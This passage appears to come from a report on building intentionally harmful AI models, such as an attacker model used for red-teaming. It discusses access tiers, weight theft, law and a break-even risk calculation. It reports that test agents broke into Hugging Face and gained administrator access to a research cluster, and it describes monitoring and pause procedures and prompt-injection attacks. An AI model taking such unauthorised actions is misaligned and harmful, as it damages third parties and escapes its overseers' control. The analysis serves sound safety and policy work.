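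The other main changes concern how quickly people respond. After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring software detecting something worrying in the models' written reasoning or actions. After the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

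An hour from detection to pause is short compared with the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face, but it helps only if the software catches the early signs. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once and to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert. This account of the defences is OpenAI's own, and several of them were still in development when OpenAI published it.

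A red-team generator is often easier to contain than the agents in that incident, which needed a working computer and tools to attempt their hacking tasks. In training, GPT-Red usually writes text that OpenAI's software inserts into a simulated web page or file, so it needs no internet connection. Tests on live systems, such as the office vending machine, are an exception. After the vending machine test, OpenAI reported the weaknesses GPT-Red had found.

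### Internal, vetted and open access

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from its deployed models. *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, an article by The Next Web, says the company considers it too dangerous for anyone else to go near. OpenAI's own, milder explanation is that it wants to keep GPT-Red's malicious capabilities away from hostile actors while passing on the benefit through models trained to resist its attacks. Users of those models benefit, but other developers can't test their products against GPT-Red, and outside researchers can't use it to check OpenAI's results.

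Sharing a model with a trusted evaluator partly solves this problem. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute helpful-only variants of its models and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, so the institute could test how well the safeguards prevented biological misuse. OpenAI also did custom work to secure this access. The arrangement provides a second opinion without making the model public, but it depends on the company's willingness to take part.

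Some developers give a wider group of outsiders access to cyber models, which refuse fewer requests and are meant to help people defend computer systems. These models weren't built to protect other models, but they raise the same question of whom to trust. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

| Version | Who can use it | What it allows |
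|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The public | General use with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group of partners, starting with defenders of critical infrastructure | Specialised work such as authorised attempts to break into a system |

GPT-5.5-Cyber is mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. In OpenAI's examples, the public version of GPT-5.5 declines to write a working attack for a known software flaw, and the version with Trusted Access writes one for a test system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will prepare to use the attack against a live website. Its users go through stronger checks, and OpenAI monitors for misuse. Since June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models have also needed phishing-resistant account protection,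 because a stolen login would otherwise give a criminal the same access.

The weights stay on OpenAI's computers, so the company can cut off a user who breaks the rules. But a vetted security tester could still aim the model at a system without permission, because knowing who the user is doesn't establish who owns the target. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

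Companies have set different limits on access. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of verified users a week after Anthropic limited its more powerful Mythos model to 11 organisations. In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to a group of trusted partners, according to The Hacker News (2026). Wider access helps more defenders but also creates more accounts that criminals could steal or misuse.

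Vetting is much less effective when the developer hands over the weights, because one recipient who breaks the agreement can make the model public. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights had leaked permanently. The clearer case is Meta's first LLaMA model, which leaked in 2023 after the company began sharing it with approved researchers.

Publishing a harmful model openly, as Zhao and Dong did with Jinx, gives all researchers equal access but gives up all control over its use. Casper and colleagues note that a company can withdraw or repair a model it runs itself, but cannot reliably stop people from using copies they have downloaded. Open release therefore makes most sense for models that add little to what is already available, such as a small toxic model or a model organism with a harmless quirk.

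### Secrecy or sharing with defenders

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagrees with those who see the break-in as a reason for tighter secrecy. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, he says AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and calls for every defender to have broad access to AI. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models, so it has an interest in this view. But its experience supports part of his argument, because commercial models refused to analyse the records of the attack, while an open-weight model analysed them.

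Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were also running into high refusal rates across leading models. Vetted access can help, but a company has to apply in advance, and a small organisation in the middle of an attack may not have time. Defenders can use a model on their own computers immediately, without sending confidential records to another company.

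This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models that will discuss attacks, but a much weaker one for releasing a trained attacker, because Hugging Face needed help understanding what had happened and an ordinary model could provide that.

The strongest reason to share an attacker is that other developers could use it to harden their own models. A company can provide much of that benefit by running its attacker against another developer's product and reporting the results privately, as OpenAI did with the vending machine. It could also share old attacks once the affected developers have fixed the weaknesses. Both approaches keep the attacker's weights in one place, but other developers would have to rely on the cooperation of its owner, who may be a competitor.

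Secrecy also protects less than it might appear to. Yin and colleagues' small attacker beat GPT-5.6 Luna in nearly every scenario, and a criminal with modest resources might build a similar attacker without seeing GPT-Red. Keeping GPT-Red private still denies criminals a stronger and more general attacker, but developers can't assume that this makes them safe.

### What the law requires

The UK has the most direct legal restriction on models built to generate child sexual abuse images. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made or adapted to create such images, or to help create them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence covers programs, electronic files and online services, so it can apply to a model's weights. The Act provides defences for crime prevention and investigation, the intelligence agencies and the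 regulator Ofcom, but no general defence for safety research.

The offence was not yet in force on 25 August 2026. The law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that only some parts of the Act came into force on 29 June. One of those parts allows the government to make regulations protecting authorised testers from prosecution, with conditions that it can enforce through fines. The reason for this power, according to a government memorandum to the UK Parliament, is that developers can't tell when their safeguards fail unless someone tests them. No tester is protected until ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester.

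Even then, the protection may not extend to building an anti-expert. The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology was made to produce illegal material or could produce it. Training a new model on such material, to subtract that model from another, is a different activity. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence targets offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers, but a developer would be unwise to rely on this statement of intent as a defence. Other laws already prohibit possessing the images that such training would require.

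Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to protect the weights of their most capable models against outside thieves and insiders. Models less capable than one the public can already download are exempt. The code also provides for independent evaluators to have access, with some exceptions, to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act has separately required adequate cybersecurity for these models since August 2025, and it set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce that requirement. Because the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market, it is less clear how it applies to an attacker model that a company keeps in-house.

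California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Since January 2026, large developers of frontier models have had to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, so it could apply to an attacker built from a very large model but not to a toxic GPT-2. Developers must follow the security practices they publish, but the law doesn't set a minimum level such as RAND's level 3 or 4.

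## When does building one do more harm than good?

To decide whether to build a harmful model, a developer has to compare the safety gained beyond what a harmless substitute would give with the expected harm beyond what bad actors could already do. Good security makes the model less dangerous to keep, but the developer still has to make this comparison. For example, a model that stops a million attacks adds no safety if a prompt would have stopped the same attacks. The added harm can also be very small, as with a model that writes insults, because the internet is already full of them.

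### Marginal risk

Researchers call the extra harm "marginal risk." In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk general-purpose open-weight models add to what society already faces from closed models and older technology such as web search. A model's accurate answer about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia, even though the answer looks alarming.

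Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes how much of this harm already happens, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that the new model makes things worse, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies weren't necessarily wrong, but they did not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk.

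The method gives different results for different harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which anyone who downloads a suitably fine-tuned image model can make without skill, sometimes on a phone.

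These estimates go out of date quickly. The one for software flaws dates from February 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November 2026, describes a model trained specifically to find flaws that attackers could exploit. The baseline also changes with every release, so the gradual build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about can go unnoticed. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 10%, it would end up about 2.6 times as high. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to review the cumulative risk from time to time.

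Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no way to trade benefits against marginal risk. A break-even calculation does.

### A break-even calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker model, used to train a company's products, prevents 30,000 successful attacks a year. A harmless substitute would prevent half of them, so the safety gained is 15,000 attacks. If a criminal stole the model, the theft would enable 200,000 successful attacks beyond what criminals could manage already. The project breaks even when the yearly chance of theft is:

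$$p^{*} = \frac{D - S}{H} = \frac{30{,}000 - 15{,}000}{200{,}000} = 7.5\%$$

$D$ is the number of attacks the harmful model prevents, $S$ is the number the substitute would prevent, and $H$ is the number a theft would add. At a 5% chance of theft, the expected harm is 10,000 attacks, and the project does more good than harm. At 10%, it is 20,000 attacks, and the company should use the substitute.

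The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Safety gained | Added by a theft | Break-even chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | 200,000 | 7.5% |
| The substitute improves and prevents 27,000 attacks | 3,000 | 200,000 | 1.5% |
| Other companies' models are unprotected, so a thief has more targets | 15,000 | 600,000 | 2.5% |
| Criminals can already carry out three-quarters of the 200,000 attacks | 15,000 | 50,000 | 30% |
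| The company shares its findings and other developers fix many of the weaknesses | 25,000 | 100,000 | 25% |

If the substitute improves and other companies' models are also unprotected, the break-even chance falls to 0.5%. Sharing the findings more than triples that chance, because it increases the benefit and leaves a thief with fewer targets.

Nobody outside the companies has good figures for any of these quantities, and the companies probably don't know the chance of theft either. The calculation still helps identify which unknown matters most. If reasonable estimates of the chance of theft range from 1% to 20%, the project in the example could do more good than harm or more harm than good, and the company would do better to spend money on security than on refining its estimate of the benefit.

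The calculation also treats all attacks as equally bad, which is tolerable for stolen passwords but makes it useless for pandemics. It counts theft but not misuse by staff or damage the model does while it runs. Kapoor and colleagues note a similar limit in their own method, which covers only risks that someone has already thought of. Before July 2026, few people would have included the risk of their own test agents breaking into another company.

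### The case for building

Supporters argue first that attackers will build these tools whatever defenders do. Some evidence supports this. Outside researchers found the imitated-reasoning attack at about the same time as an early version of GPT-Red did, and Yin and colleagues' small attacker beat one of OpenAI's newest models without OpenAI's help. But it also matters how soon attackers could build them. If criminals would take two years to build an equivalent model, stealing one gives them a two-year head start, and the harm done in those two years counts against the project. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, told reporters that outsiders couldn't easily "just go and train a super-attacker using this idea", according to The Next Web. If that is right, criminals are less likely to build their own, and a stolen copy of GPT-Red would be more useful to them.

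A better argument for building a harmful model is that defenders need hard examples, since they learn little from attacks they already resist. OpenAI's own comparisons suggest that prompted attackers, the harmless substitute, are much less effective than trained ones, at least for prompt injection, though human testers still catch problems that GPT-Red misses.

Supporters also point out that copies of open models with their refusals removed are cheap and plentiful. In 2023, removing the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model took one GPU and less than $200. A thief therefore gains little from stealing another such model of ordinary ability. But there is also less reason to make one, because a researcher who needs it can often download it. With both the risk and the benefit reduced, the decision matters little for weak models. This reasoning mostly doesn't apply to a helpful-only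 version of a model that is months ahead of any open model.

### The case against

The rarer a trained attacker's skills are, the more it helps its developer and the more harm its theft would do. A developer therefore can't claim both that its attacker finds weaknesses no one else can find and that criminals would gain little from having it.

The benefits and the risks can also fall on different people. Only OpenAI's customers get models that have trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI reports that attacks tailored to one defender often fail against others, but that the imitated-reasoning attack works reliably against a wide range of models. When it replayed a set of GPT-Red's training attacks on models outside that training, they succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. People using a rival's product, or an old version of OpenAI's own, might therefore suffer much of the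 harm from a theft. A company that counts only its own customers would set its break-even chance too high.

Training attackers and defenders against each other could make this trade-off worse over time. OpenAI intends to train each new attacker against stronger defenders, and expects this to produce stronger attackers. The newest defenders keep up, but older and unprotected systems don't. If each generation of attacker doubled the number of attacks a thief could carry out while the safety gained stayed the same, the break-even chance of theft in the invented example would fall from 7.5% to 3.75% and then to about 1.9%. A project that was worthwhile in its first year could do more harm than good by its third, even if its security didn't change. Sharing fixes more widely would slow this decline.

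A team can describe almost any dangerous project as safety work, because a defender might want to test against any dangerous ability. This claim is hard to challenge if the people who want to build the model also estimate its benefits. A company can guard against this by requiring teams to name the product they will protect, list the harmless methods they have already tried, and state in advance what result would end the project. Someone outside the team should then decide whether the project goes ahead.

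### What biology has learned from gain-of-function research

Biologists have argued for more than a decade about a similar trade-off in gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new properties. The disputed experiments make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would reveal which mutations to watch for in the wild, while critics feared an accident or a copycat.

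In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a panel review each risky proposal instead. One condition for funding was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, which is a version of the harmless-substitute test.

Later policy has been unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes a broader 2024 policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported that they missed the deadline. The U.S. Government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, in July 2026.

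The new policy is based on the view that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh its risks. It ends federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. An independent body reviews borderline proposals and can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rules didn't apply. Anyone who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

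Scientists' reactions to new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research show how similar rules for AI could go wrong. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation think the wording is too vague. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter rules, as saying the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The article also reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A ban on "harmful models" could also be too broad, covering a GPT-2 that produces toxic text as well as a frontier model built to carry out attacks.

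The comparison with AI holds in several respects. In both fields, researchers create a danger in order to prepare for it, the people proposing the work also benefit from it, and an accident can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Independent review therefore makes sense in both.

Harmful models differ from virus samples in how they can be stolen and how they spread. Someone who steals a virus sample needs a laboratory and skilled staff to grow more of it. A stolen model can be copied in minutes, and the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. But a virus can spread from one infected worker with no further human help, while a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a running agent is less predictable than a file, but its operator can still switch it off.

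A developer that learns of a new attack can also retrain its model and update every customer it serves online faster than anyone could immunise people against a new virus. An attacker model directly supplies training material for the defence, and the developer can measure the improvement within months, while an enhanced virus helps defenders much less directly. But Tse and colleagues note that an improvement to an open-weight model helps only if the people running copies choose to install the update.

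On balance, the comparison justifies outside review of the most dangerous models but not a general ban on building them. It fits best when the model deals with biology, but the US policy mostly exempts such models. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), purely computational research stays eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern, and a government group will monitor AI's use in biology. The ban also doesn't yet cover privately funded work, which includes most frontier AI research.

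### A small toxic anti-expert

Building an intentionally harmful model is safe enough, but there is seldom a good reason to do it now. If the model were stolen, it would add almost no risk, so even a small benefit would justify building it. But there may well be no benefit, because safety prompts and self-criticism work as well or better on many chat models. A research group studying how toxicity works inside a model has a better reason to build one than a company trying to protect a product.

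Building an anti-expert would be easier to justify if prompts failed to fix a problem in a particular model and a small anti-expert fixed it without making the model's answers worse. It would be harder to justify if the training text included private or illegal material, which a model can sometimes reproduce, or if the anti-expert were a copy of a frontier model with its safeguards removed.

### A frontier attacker

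A company should build an intentionally harmful model only if it can protect the model against a serious thief and will help others fix the weaknesses the model finds. By that standard, OpenAI was probably right to build GPT-Red. The substitutes OpenAI tested were clearly weaker, and GPT-6 Astra showed a real improvement on an outside benchmark, although other changes to Astra may explain part of it.

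The benefit of building GPT-Red may only narrowly outweigh the harm. OpenAI announced the model on 15 July 2026, and by 19 July its own test agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. There is no sign that the agents took any weights, but after such an incident a company can't assume that its chance of theft is close to zero. OpenAI reported GPT-Red's findings after the vending machine test, and reporting findings to many more developers would greatly strengthen the case for building it.

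Because the break-even point moves, developers need to decide again before building each new attacker. The case for building the next one would be weaker if a prompted model, or a small attacker trained for a few weeks, made defenders almost as robust, or if GPT-Red's successors kept getting better at breaking other companies' models while those companies received no fixes. A confirmed theft of a comparable model from any leading developer would also be a reason to stop until security improved.

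### A model tuned for biological harm

The value of this model depends almost entirely on whether someone is about to publish the weights it was tuned from. Suppose, again with invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that outsiders could tune a new model to cause 1,000 units of harm. If the developer publishes without testing, the expected harm is 100 units. If the developer first tests a tuned copy, always recognises a dangerous model and withholds it, harm can occur only if someone steals the tuned copy. At a 5% chance of theft, the expected harm is 10% × 5% × 1,000 = 5 units.

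If the developer never planned to publish, the tuned copy adds those 5 units without preventing a release. It might still help the developer set its filters, but a helpful-only version and harmless test questions can provide most of that help.

OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss passes this test because the findings contributed to the company's decision about whether to release the weights. Tse and colleagues go further and treat worst-case testing as necessary before any frontier open-weight release. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models, so Z.AI is recommending testing that it would have to do itself.

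A developer can reduce the danger by first testing a copy with only its safeguards removed. If that copy is already too dangerous to release, further training would only make it worse. If further training is needed, a small team should do it on isolated computers and delete the weights and training data afterwards. Building the model does more harm than good if the developer has already committed to the release and no test result would change that decision. The same is true if the developer keeps the further-trained model as a permanent research tool or shares it for others to study.

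### An openly released attacker

Publishing an attacker model's weights effectively raises the chance of theft to 100%. It also spreads the benefit, because every developer can train against the model. If the release in the original example prevented another 60,000 attacks on other companies' products, the total prevented would be 75,000, still far below the 200,000 that criminals would add.

Timing also favors criminals, who can use the model on the day it is released, while a developer needs weeks to retrain and some customers never update. Criminals don't need much skill, because one capable team can modify an open model and repackage it for ordinary users to download and run, as Tse and colleagues describe. A developer also can't undo the release if its estimate proves wrong, a point Casper and colleagues stress about open weights in general.

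No one should release a frontier attacker model on current evidence. Staged access gives defenders most of the benefit at a lower risk. Z.AI staged access to its GLM-5.3 model, starting with vetted security partners in controlled settings and publishing the full weights only after safety evaluations. An attacker model's owner could first give vetted developers time to fix their products, and might never need to publish the weights.

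Publishing a small research attacker lets others check the results, and it adds little to what criminals already have if the developers of its targets have fixed the weaknesses it exploits. The same would be true of today's frontier attackers if independent tests found that they did no better than public tools against the models and agents people use, including old versions and open-weight copies that no one updates.
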